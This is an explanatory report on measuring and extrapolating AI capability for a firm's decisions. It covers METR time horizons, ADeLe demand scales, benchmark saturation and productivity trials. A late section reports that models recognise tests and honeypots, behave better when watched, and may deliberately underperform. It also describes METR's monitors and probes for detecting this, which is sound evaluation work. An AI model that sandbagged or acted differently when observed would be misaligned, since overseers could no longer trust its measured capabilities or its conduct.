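The first model closely resembles Claude Opus 4.6 as METR measured it in March 2026, with a 50 per cent horizon just under 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes. The formula gives it an 82 per cent chance of finishing a one-hour job, so the firm should expect it to fail nearly one such job in five, though someone who hears "12 hours" might expect near-certain success.

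METR's tasks take people between a second and a little over 20 hours. The 48-hour figure therefore depends entirely on the curve keeping its shape beyond the range of the tasks. Even the 12-hour horizon rests on little data, since METR had measured human times for very few of its longest tasks. Many tasks are close in length to the 99 per cent horizon, but checking a success rate that high would take about 300 attempts without a failure.

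Results on much harder tasks affect even the 71-minute figure, which looks safest because many tasks are about that long. This is because a curve with two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom separately. METR notes that a model could improve on tasks it solves a fifth of the time and end up with a lower 80 per cent horizon. Moss (2026) goes further in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, describing METR's 80 per cent horizons as "an order of magnitude off".

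### Trying other curves

METR tested how easy tasks affect the fit by altering Opus 4.6's record so that the model had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, yet the 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 per cent horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

This happens because METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9 per cent therefore counts ten times as much against a curve as a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 50 per cent. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks, so the fitted curve is shallower, which makes the 50 per cent horizon longer and the 80 per cent horizon shorter. The mistake METR corrected in March also made the curves too shallow, because it penalised steep slopes.

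METR tried 11 alternatives. One capped the predicted success rate at 99.5 per cent, another gave every model the same slope, and others replaced the formula with a local average. For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50 per cent horizon and about 2 for the 80 per cent horizon. The differences were generally smaller for other models, whose horizons were further from the longest tasks in the suite.

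METR then tested how well the curves predicted results they had not been fitted to. For each model, METR left out every attempt at one family of similar tasks, fitted each curve to the remaining results and predicted the missing ones. It repeated this for each of about 80 families. Leaving out single tasks would have been too easy a test, because results on the other tasks in the family would have made the missing results much easier to predict.

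The curve with a common slope predicted best, although several others came close. Giving each model its own slope evidently added more noise than information. METR's published figures imply that the common slope gives Opus 4.6 a 50 per cent horizon of a little over eight hours and a β of about 0.84. The model's predicted success would be about 86 per cent instead of 82 on a one-hour task, but about 19 per cent instead of 30 on a 48-hour task. The choice of curve therefore matters much less for one-hour tasks than for tasks longer than any in the suite.

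### Noise in the human times

The task lengths are uncertain. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where METR had only an expert's estimate, the factor is four. With this much noise, the tasks that appear longest will tend to be shorter than they appear, so a model that solves them gets credit for longer tasks than it completed.

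METR tried two corrections. Capping every task at eight hours shortened recent models' 50 per cent horizons by 10 to 15 per cent. The other, SIMEX, adds extra noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to a dataset with no noise. It reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. It also narrowed the range of horizons from four of the curves, from about 8 to 12 hours to between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

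That agreement shows that the curves respond differently to noise, but not that seven or eight hours is correct. When METR added about as much noise as it thought the data already contained, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. METR could not rule out any true reduction between zero and 60 per cent.

Another possible error works in the opposite direction. METR averaged only the times of human testers who completed a task and did not account for those who failed. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 robustness check did account for them and produced longer horizons. Correcting only for noise, or only for human failures, could therefore make an estimate less accurate.

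### Whether human time measures difficulty

All of these curves assume that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this in October on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item response theory to estimate the systems' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together:

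log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βθ

Here α is the system's ability and θ is the task's difficulty for AI systems. METR's curve in effect sets θ equal to the logarithm of the time humans take to complete the task. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated from the results how θ depends on that time. They also allowed a task, or a whole family of tasks, to be harder or easier than expected for its length.

Researchers found that difficulty was nearly flat across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, and outside that range it rose almost in a straight line with task length. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

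To test their method, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. On average, their curves beat a common-slope version of METR's curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves almost coincide. The flat stretch therefore matters little for the best models of 2026, but a firm choosing a small, cheap model for short jobs should take it into account. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that tasks longer than those in the current suite could produce another flat or unusually steep stretch.

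Their data also show that success depends on much besides a task's length. In 83 per cent of system-task pairs, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60 per cent expected if length alone set the probability of success. A success rate that is right for a group of tasks can therefore be wrong for most of the tasks in it, as with GPT-5, whose runs mostly gave the same result on any one task.

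Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a much weaker guide to whether an AI system will succeed at it, and where it is, an evaluator needs other information about the task too. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of a low correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a weak predictor across a broad range of workplace tasks.

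### ADeLe's demand scales

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", rates each question on 18 scales. The ADeLe Team used these ratings to check whether benchmarks measure the abilities they name. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) also used them to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly.

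Eleven of the scales cover general abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs. Five cover areas of knowledge, from natural science to everyday life. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it contains, because both affect success without requiring a particular ability. A model may have memorised a common question, for example. Ten easy sums marked as a single question need no more skill than one sum, but they give the model ten chances to make a mistake. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, and is 75 for a multiple-choice question with four options.

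Each scale runs from 0, meaning that the question makes no such demand, to "5 or above". As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could answer a question at each level as at the level below, so roughly one person in ten could answer a level-2 question and one in a thousand a level-4 question. The calibration is only approximate. A well-known puzzle about false beliefs asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne moves it while Sally is away. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle might rate 4 for understanding minds, although far more than one adult in a thousand can answer it.

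The ratings cover 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, assigned all roughly 290,000 ratings. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Their agreement with GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good.

Zhou and colleagues left out tasks that required long answers. They also removed about 12 per cent of the questions because two AI graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. Their results therefore apply to short questions with clear answers, unlike most of the firm's programming jobs.

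### Building an ability profile

To build a profile, the researchers ran each of 15 language models on all the questions. For each scale, they grouped the questions by level and kept only those whose other demands were no higher than that level, so that a failure was less likely to come from one of the other demands. They then fitted a logistic curve to the success rates. The model's ability on that scale is roughly the level at which it would succeed half the time.

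On knowledge of natural science, this left 3,785 questions for Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, and gave it an ability of 4.3. Its average score on those questions was 62 per cent. The main advantage of an ability estimate over a score is that it does not depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the average would fall below 40 per cent, but the ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change.

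A profile can also explain why a model gets very different scores on similarly named benchmarks. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, have demands of about 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. Questions in OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems, have demands of about 4 and sometimes 5, and it answered only 13.3 per cent correctly. It scored 59.1 per cent on GPQA, whose questions require easier reasoning than the olympiad sets but also a lot of scientific knowledge.

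Estimates at the top of the scale are less certain because the battery has very few questions at level 5 or above, and the best models still answered many of them correctly. To complete the curves, Zhou and colleagues assumed that every model's success rate falls to zero at level 20, and gave this assumption half the weight in the fit. An ability estimate above 5 is therefore an extrapolation, as METR's figure for a 48-hour task would be.

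### Predicting single questions

The researchers made the predictions with a program called an assessor. For each language model, they trained a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, to estimate the probability of success from a question's 19 numbers. They compared it with two assessors that used the question's wording. One was an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama, trained further to predict success from the full text. The other was a random forest that received only a numerical average of the words.

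Two measures describe how well an assessor performs. The first, AUROC, is the chance that the assessor gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The second, calibration error, is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), gives both for each model. The table shows averages weighted towards the stronger models, with calibration error in brackets, in percentage points.

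| Questions predicted | Demand ratings | Further-trained Llama | Average of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.84 (4.3) | 0.81 (3.2) |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.79 (7.5) | 0.74 (4.7) |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 (3.7) | 0.69 (12.1) | 0.48 (11.4) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama separated successes from failures as well as the demand ratings did, but it took 300 GPU hours for each model, compared with four seconds for the demand ratings. The demand ratings were most useful on new benchmarks. Question wording changes between benchmarks, so patterns that helped on the old ones could be misleading. The assessor that used only an average of the words did slightly worse than guessing on the new benchmarks.

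An AUROC of 0.75 means that, given a random pair of the firm's jobs, one that the model would complete and one that it would fail, the assessor would rank the first as more likely to succeed about three times out of four. That is accurate enough to help the firm decide which jobs to try first, but too weak to determine which results can go unchecked.

Forecasts can also do well on one of the two measures and worse on the other. AUROC for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model tested, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while the calibration error was only 1.5 points. The forecasts were about right on average, but much worse at picking out the questions o1 would fail. GPT-4o's AUROC fell less, from 0.88 to 0.83.

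Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker results on new benchmarks. Some benchmarks combine demands in ways that no other benchmark in the battery does, so the assessor had nothing similar to learn from. The battery also had too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. The second problem is probably worse now, since o1 already answered 84 per cent of the battery correctly and the leading models of late 2026 are far stronger. To predict their failures, an evaluator would need to add much harder questions and extend the scales.

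### Measurement layouts

On some tasks, a strength can make up for a weakness, while other tasks are only as manageable as their hardest part. Evaluators can build either assumption into a measurement layout, a statistical model of how a system's abilities and a task's demands combine to produce success or failure. Bayesian inference then estimates the abilities from the results, with a range of plausible values for each. Burden and colleagues proposed this method in 2023 as "Bayesian triangulation". According to Zhou and colleagues, that work covered a narrower set of abilities, such as navigation and vision, and needed experts to build the model and rate the test items.

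Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, combined measurement layouts with automated ratings like ADeLe's. For each ability a task needs, they subtract the demand from the system's ability to get a margin, then combine the margins into one probability of success. Suppose a task needs two abilities, and the system exceeds one demand by 2 and falls short of the other by 1.5. If strengths can offset weaknesses, the margins can be averaged to 0.25, which the logistic function converts to a success rate of 56 per cent. If the weakest ability decides the outcome, the margin is −1.5 and the success rate is 18 per cent. (Both figures leave out a constant that the full model also estimates.) Their formula has a setting that can be adjusted to either of these extremes or anything in between.

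Their test battery shows how hard it is to separate abilities. They began with 18 abilities, different from ADeLe's, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate the demands of nearly 20,000 questions. They dropped two abilities because the raters did not agree well enough on the demands. The other 16 often occurred together in the same questions, so the researchers merged them into eight groups. Every question required language, but 97 per cent did so only at levels 1 or 2, so an evaluator can learn very little from them about how a system would cope with more demanding language. The ranges of plausible values are useful here because an ability with little evidence gets a wide one.

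Prunty and colleagues also asked 410 employees in six areas of work what their own jobs require. Each employee chose five important activities, picked the five abilities that mattered most for each, and divided 100 points among those abilities. The researchers then scored a system's suitability for each activity by averaging its abilities, weighted by these points.

A suitability score is not a probability of success. The employees reported how important each ability was, not how much of it the work required, so the score can't show whether a system is good enough. If two systems would both fail at an activity, one can still score higher than the other. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot. The firm could use them to pick two models to try on customer support, but it would need a pilot to learn how many support requests each could handle.

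### Evidence beyond pass and fail

All the methods so far learn from a record of successes and failures, which becomes less informative as models solve more of a test. Two models that solve every task have the same record, even if one solved them much more skilfully. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) examined whether transcripts of solved tasks could tell such models apart.

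For each half-year, the researchers took the tasks that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. They collected the new models' correct solutions to those tasks and used them to try to predict how well the same models would do on the harder ones. The tests covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, and the main experiment included 16 new models.

The best method was to have a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which came from the more capable system. Its average squared error was 0.26, about a fifth of the error from predicting that each new model would match the average of the older ones. Three other methods, including one based on features such as the length and style of the transcripts, did not do significantly better than predicting the average.

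The simple prediction was easy to beat because new models are usually better than older ones. Part of the improvement may therefore come from recognising that the new group was stronger, which a forecaster could have guessed from the release dates. But the transcripts seem to have contained more useful information than that. When the researchers hid the models' reasoning, the error rose about three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. Hiding tool use raised it about fourfold in cybersecurity but made no difference in coding.

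The method was much less reliable in other periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the simple prediction in four of the ten half-year tests. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before answering. Predictions from transcripts can therefore fail when models begin to work in a new way.

Some tasks also produce a more informative result than pass or fail, such as how fast a program runs. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-ran tasks from Terminal-Bench and found that models with tied scores differed more than tenfold on the quantity that the tests had recorded only as a pass. The firm could record running time, or how much a programmer had to correct, to learn more from each of its 200 tasks.

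Failures need the same attention, because a broken task can look hard. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 tasks that no agent had solved honestly. Only 78 were credible unsolved tasks. Fourteen had a faulty reference solution, eight ran into limits of the testing infrastructure, and four could be passed only by exploiting a flaw. The other 21 had not been confirmed to be solvable. An assessor that learned from all 125 would treat faults in the tests as signs of difficulty and wrongly predict failure on sound tasks that resembled the faulty ones.

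### Choosing which tasks to hold out

The firm can test any of these methods on its own log. Its 200 tasks fall into 40 families, so it could hide eight families, fit the method to the other 32, predict the results of the 40 hidden tasks, and repeat this until it has hidden every family once. It should compare the forecasts with the simplest alternative, predicting 70 per cent for every task.

A common way to compare forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose the model succeeds on 90 per cent of short jobs and 50 per cent of long ones, and the firm has equal numbers of each. Forecasting the average of 70 per cent for every job would score 0.21, while forecasting 90 per cent for short jobs and 50 per cent for long ones would score 0.17. This improvement, though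 small, is the most that anyone could gain from knowing whether a job is short or long.

The hidden tasks should differ from the rest in the same way that the future jobs will differ from the past ones:

| Jobs the firm wants to predict | What to hide | Sign that the method has failed |
|---|---|---|
| More jobs of the same kinds | Whole families of tasks | It predicts no better than the overall success rate |
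| A kind of work it has not tested | Everything from one existing kind of work | It cannot tell successes from failures, even if the average is right |
| Longer jobs than it has tested | The longest tasks | Its forecasts for them are consistently too high or too low |

A method can pass the easiest of these tests and fail a harder one. The assessor that averaged the words of a question had an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks but 0.48 on new benchmarks. Someone who tested it only by holding out individual questions would have greatly overestimated how well it works on new benchmarks.

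The firm also has to allow for the small number of hidden families. Suppose a curve predicts 80 per cent success on the 40 hidden tasks, and the model solves only 24, or 60 per cent. If the tasks were independent, a gap that large would almost never occur by chance. But with the within-family correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, the 40 tasks provide only as much information as about 13 independent ones, and a correct curve would miss by that much roughly 7 per cent of the time. The firm should suspect the curve and test it on more families before dropping it.

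Hiding tasks gives only limited evidence about very long jobs. An evaluator could fit METR's curve to tasks under 4 hours and check its forecasts on tasks of 4 to 20 hours. Accurate forecasts would be a reason to trust the curve somewhat beyond 20 hours. But METR has no 48-hour tasks to hide, so the only way to check the figure of 30 per cent is to have the model attempt some.

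## Carrying a test result over to real use

The forecasts in the previous section cover tasks the model has never attempted, but they assume that it will attempt them under test conditions. At the firm, programmers will give the model their own jobs, in their own words, and decide for themselves whether to keep the result. This difference between the test and later use is an example of distribution shift. A test has ecological validity if its results hold where people will use the system.

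A difference between the test and real use matters only if success depends on it, and it can help as well as hurt. A firm's programmers may describe a job less clearly than the test instructions did, but they can also answer the model's questions.

### How ordinary work differs from a test

METR describes its self-contained, precisely specified tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work. A job at the firm might differ from such a task in all of these ways:

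| What differs | In the test | At the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | They state exactly what counts as finished | "The export page is slow again" |
| Context | The task files contain everything necessary | Some of it is in old emails or a colleague's memory |
| Other people | None | A designer and a customer both have to agree |
| Feedback | Automatic tests run within seconds | A fault may appear only at the end of the month |
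| Standard of success | The tests pass | A colleague accepts the code and will have to maintain it |
| Signs of a test | Invented names and an artificial-looking system | Real customers and real data |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks. Even its messy tasks had automatic scoring, so the finding is better evidence that messiness lowers performance than of how large the drop would be in ordinary work.

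The firm can partly correct for missing context. METR's task lengths come from people who were new to each task, so the firm should rate its jobs by the time a newcomer would need. Suppose one of its programmers needs an hour for a job and a newcomer would need four. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the curve in the previous section predicts 66 per cent success on a four-hour task, which is a better forecast for this job than the 82 per cent it predicts for a one-hour task.

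Slow feedback is harder to correct for. A model that cannot check its work during a job cannot fix its mistakes. Work with slow feedback is also harder to train for, because reinforcement learning is difficult to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that work with answers that are harder to check may not have seen the same speedup.

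### Passing the tests and passing a review

An automatic test checks only what somebody thought to test for. A reviewer who judges the work as a whole also considers whether the code is readable, fits the rest of the project and will be easy to change later. In a follow-up to its work on time horizons, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when scored this way.

METR reported in a March 2026 entry in its *Notes* that project maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes by recent agents that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. If the same share held for a model that scores 80 per cent on the benchmark, maintainers would accept only about 40 per cent of its attempts.

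METR concludes that a naive reading of benchmark scores may overstate how useful agents are "without more elicitation or human feedback". In ordinary work, a programmer whose change is rejected gets comments and tries again, so the acceptance rate after one round of corrections is probably higher. Reviewers also reject some of their colleagues' work. The firm could allow for this by mixing in changes by its own programmers, with the names removed, and comparing the two rates.

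Some tests apply the standards of paid work from the start. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an AI system's work on a project with a paid professional's. The system's "automation rate" is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good. Human Progress' *A significant increase in digital labor automation* reports that the best agent at the benchmark's release scored 2.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 8.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 per cent.

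Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find the relevant context and use tools, and Epoch AI held them to the standard it expects of its staff. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) summed up the result as "not yet". *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average of 65 per cent for the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In February, an Epoch AI researcher had tried to hand some of his own tasks over to AI, and it had failed them all. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers a later round, in which neither model met the staff standard, although they led Epoch AI's index of general capability.

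The 65 per cent is the average share of the scoring criteria that a model met, not the share of tasks it finished. An article with sound data and clear prose but a misleading chart could meet most of the criteria and still be unfit to publish. The Remote Labor Index would count that article as a failure, which helps explain how leading models can score 65 per cent on one test of realistic work and 16 per cent on another. Epoch AI's result also comes from only 11 tasks from one organisation, so it is only a rough guide to office work elsewhere.

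### METR's November 2026 update

METR has tried to extend its measurements to longer tasks and to tasks that no program can score. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that leading models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

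Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Independent errors in these estimates would partly cancel out across many tasks, but a shared bias would not. If the estimates were consistently 1.5 times the true times, a measured horizon of 40 hours would correspond to a true horizon of about 27 hours.

Models did less well on tasks that require judgment. In one, they rated philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. In another, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, writes that METR employees considered none of the designs useful. Faisal also reports that none was good enough for METR to use, but adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

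These accounts are compatible if a design could meet the threshold and still not be worth using. In that case, the ratings show an improvement that doesn't appear in the number of usable designs, which stayed at zero. However, there were few judgment tasks, so they are weak evidence of how quickly models will improve at such work.

METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, before its release, to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and the model's performance on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, though it was not certain.

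For the earlier Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had scores on 212 benchmarks and still relied on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It also ran a few of its own tests, including Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Someone who has watched a model work can describe problems that no benchmark covers, although an employee of the developer is not an independent source.

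### Success rates inside AI companies

Developers can also record how often their own staff succeed with a model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how its researchers use coding agents and where the agents' performance remains uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports some of the results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*. Agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. A manager who knew only the 46 per cent figure would trust agents too little with the checks and too much with that code.

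In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data of this kind from OpenAI and Google with test-based horizons, calculated by converting models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index into METR horizons. At 80 per cent success, the test-based horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in internal use and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Faisal, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

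Ratios as large as these are fragile, because an 80 per cent horizon depends heavily on how many requests were impossible for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose 15 per cent were impossible because, say, the data did not exist. To succeed on 80 per cent of all requests, the model would then have to complete 94 per cent of the possible ones. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, this would cut the measured 80 per cent horizon to a tenth of what it would be if every request were possible. If only 5 per cent were impossible, the horizon would shrink by a factor of 1.6. Naam replies to this objection in an addendum, but anyone who uses such a ratio needs to know the share of impossible requests and how the analysis treated them.

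Human times also depend on how well the person knows the work. If OpenAI's times are for staff who know it well, a 16-minute task there might take one of METR's newcomers an hour.

A comparison at 50 per cent success is more stable, because that horizon would shrink by less than half if 15 per cent of requests were impossible. If the working week in METR's update is a 50 per cent horizon, it is 10 to 20 times the length of the tasks on which OpenAI's agents succeeded 46 per cent of the time. The figures may not cover the same models, and familiarity with the work could explain part of the difference. Still, the gap is so large that the agents would be very unlikely to finish half of the week-long jobs the firm gave them.

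Two abilities of the same model can also carry over differently from tests to real use. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported a large jump in the model's ability to write exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws.

A test result showing that a model can exploit a known flaw is fairly easy to carry over to real use, because an attack either works or fails in both settings. The value of a tool that finds flaws depends on much more, including how many false alarms people have to check and whether cheaper tools would have found the same flaws.

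### Trials that measure the effect on people's work

A success rate does not show how much time a model saves. Researchers can measure that with a randomised trial, which assigns at random who may use AI or on which tasks. In METR's 2025 trial, AI tools from early that year slowed experienced open-source developers down. Models have changed so much since then that the result describes only past tools, but it is still a reason not to infer time savings from good benchmark scores.

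METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes newer data that suggest a material speed-up, but calls the trial's design unreliable because some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot. METR's February update (2026) quotes one developer who avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, and another who compared the old way of working to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

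Holding jobs back can greatly reduce the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take five hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to one hour and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 40 per cent of the time overall. If the developer keeps four of the five fast jobs out of the trial, the measured saving is only 13 per cent. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

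Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time per task hard to interpret. Someone who supervises three jobs simultaneously for two hours has spent two hours, but adding up the time from each job's start to its finish would give six.

METR piloted a different design in November 2026, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). All participants had the same task, making a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and eight hours of active working time. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 users reached the Opus 4.6 users' eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

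Participants could not pick jobs that suited them, and nobody had to work without AI, but as a result the pilot only compares two models and does not measure how much time either saves over working unaided. The ratio also depends on how quickly the Opus 4.6 users were still improving. If they had made almost all their progress by the fifth hour, matching their final result after 4.4 hours would be a much smaller achievement than the ratio suggests.

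The task's result was also easy to measure, so the speed-up may not extend to work such as choosing a research question. If a researcher spends half their time on work that becomes 1.8 times as fast and the other half doesn't change, they finish everything only about 1.3 times as fast.

Counts of output can overstate productivity gains in the same way. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is a large gain but far less than eightfold.

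### When tests understate usefulness

Most tests give no credit for an unfinished job, but an employee can often repair it. Suppose a firm gives the model jobs that take a programmer four hours, and checking each result takes ten minutes. The model completes 30 per cent of them, another 40 per cent need an hour of repairs, and the remaining 30 per cent have to be redone from scratch. The average job then takes 10 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.3 × 240 = 106 minutes of a programmer's time, so a model with a 30 per cent success rate saves 56 per cent of that time.

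The saving depends heavily on how long checking takes. If a programmer needs two hours to be sure that the code is right, the saving falls to 10 per cent. A firm with good automatic tests may therefore benefit far more from a model than a firm without them, even if the model scores the same on both firms' jobs.

An agent that stops to ask a question also fails an unattended test, but at the firm someone can answer the question and the job can continue.

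### Feasible tasks and observed use

Low usage doesn't disprove a claim about what a model can do. Suppose the firm's managers judge that the model could do 60 of the firm's 100 kinds of job, but the logs record staff using it for only 15. The managers may have been too optimistic. But the model may be able to do all the other 45, and staff may not use it for them because they lack permission to share customer data, find the results too slow to check, or never thought of trying.

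Use also depends on money and habit. Udinmwen reports that researchers at OpenAI have run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. A firm that allowed $50 a day would see much less use of the same model. OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) found that agent use was growing faster among the company's researchers than in its other teams. Differences in the work probably explain part of that, but the comparison at least shows that one company's logs can give very different impressions depending on the team.

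Heavy use doesn't prove success either, since people may keep trying a model on jobs where it usually fails. Usage logs record only the jobs that people chose to give the model. To learn about the rest, the firm could draw 20 jobs at random from the 45 unused kinds and have the model attempt them. If it completed 12, lack of ability could not fully explain the low use.

### Models that recognise a test

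A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. According to METR, AI systems are typically aware of being tested, and they behave better when they are aware of it. A November 2026 study in METR's *Notes* used AI agents to investigate 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests. They often noticed that the setting looked fake or that the task was a honeypot (a deliberate temptation to misbehave).

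Whether a model recognises that it is being tested mainly affects claims about what it will choose to do. Suppose a firm leaves a file of passwords where the model can find it, and the model does not open it in any of 50 runs. The upper limit on its rate of opening the file is about 6 per cent, but only in situations that resemble the test. If the model recognised the test, those runs are poor evidence of what it would do with a real password file.

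A model's recognition that it is being tested could also distort measures of its capability. METR warns that capable models may moderate their performance, in which case a low score would understate what they can do. It is working on monitors to detect deliberate underperformance, and on probes that check a model's internal activity for signs that it is thinking about being tested. It may also build more realistic simulations, though it is unclear whether it can make them convincing enough.

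A model that recognises a test does not always behave differently. An evaluator can check whether it does by running the same task with and without the signs that it is a test. For example, the firm could replace invented customer names with realistic ones and see whether the model still asks permission before deleting records.

### From a test score to a decision

To decide how far to trust its 70 per cent success rate, the firm can work through four steps.

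The firm starts by using the table above to list the differences between its test and its daily work, then asks which could change the result most. Suppose the test tasks came from the firm's own code, so the context is similar. The largest remaining differences are that in daily work, colleagues will review the code and requests are often a single vague line.

The firm then tests those differences one at a time. The model passes the automatic tests on 42 of 60 tasks, and reviewers accept 30 of those solutions. The firm then gives the model the same 60 tasks with the original one-line requests, and reviewers accept only 21. Twelve tasks had accepted solutions only with the clear instructions, and three only with the vague ones. If the wording made no difference and the tasks were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time. The expected acceptance rate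 for ordinary requests is therefore nearer 35 per cent than 70, and clearer requests might raise it to 50.

The third step is a trial in the real setting. The firm should list upcoming jobs before randomly choosing which ones staff may do with the model, so that nobody can quietly withhold the most suitable jobs. It should count all the staff time spent on each job, from writing the request to the last repair, and check a month later for faults that took time to appear.

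Such a trial needs more jobs than people often expect, because jobs vary so much in length. Suppose their times typically differ from the average by a factor of 2.7 (a standard deviation of 1 on a natural logarithmic scale). The firm then needs about 33 jobs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model halves the time, and about 315 to have the same chance of detecting a 20 per cent saving. A small firm can therefore detect a large effect but probably not a modest one.

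After the trial, the firm has to keep monitoring the results, because both the model and the work can change. Suppose the share of results that reviewers accept falls from 50 to 40 per cent over six months. The provider may have altered the model, or programmers may have grown more confident and started giving it harder jobs. To tell which, the firm can rerun a fixed, private set of about 100 jobs several times each month and have reviewers judge the results by the same standard. If the model's score on that set stays near 50 per cent, the new jobs are probably harder. If it falls as well, the firm should look for a change in the model or its set-up.

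## Projecting the abilities of later models

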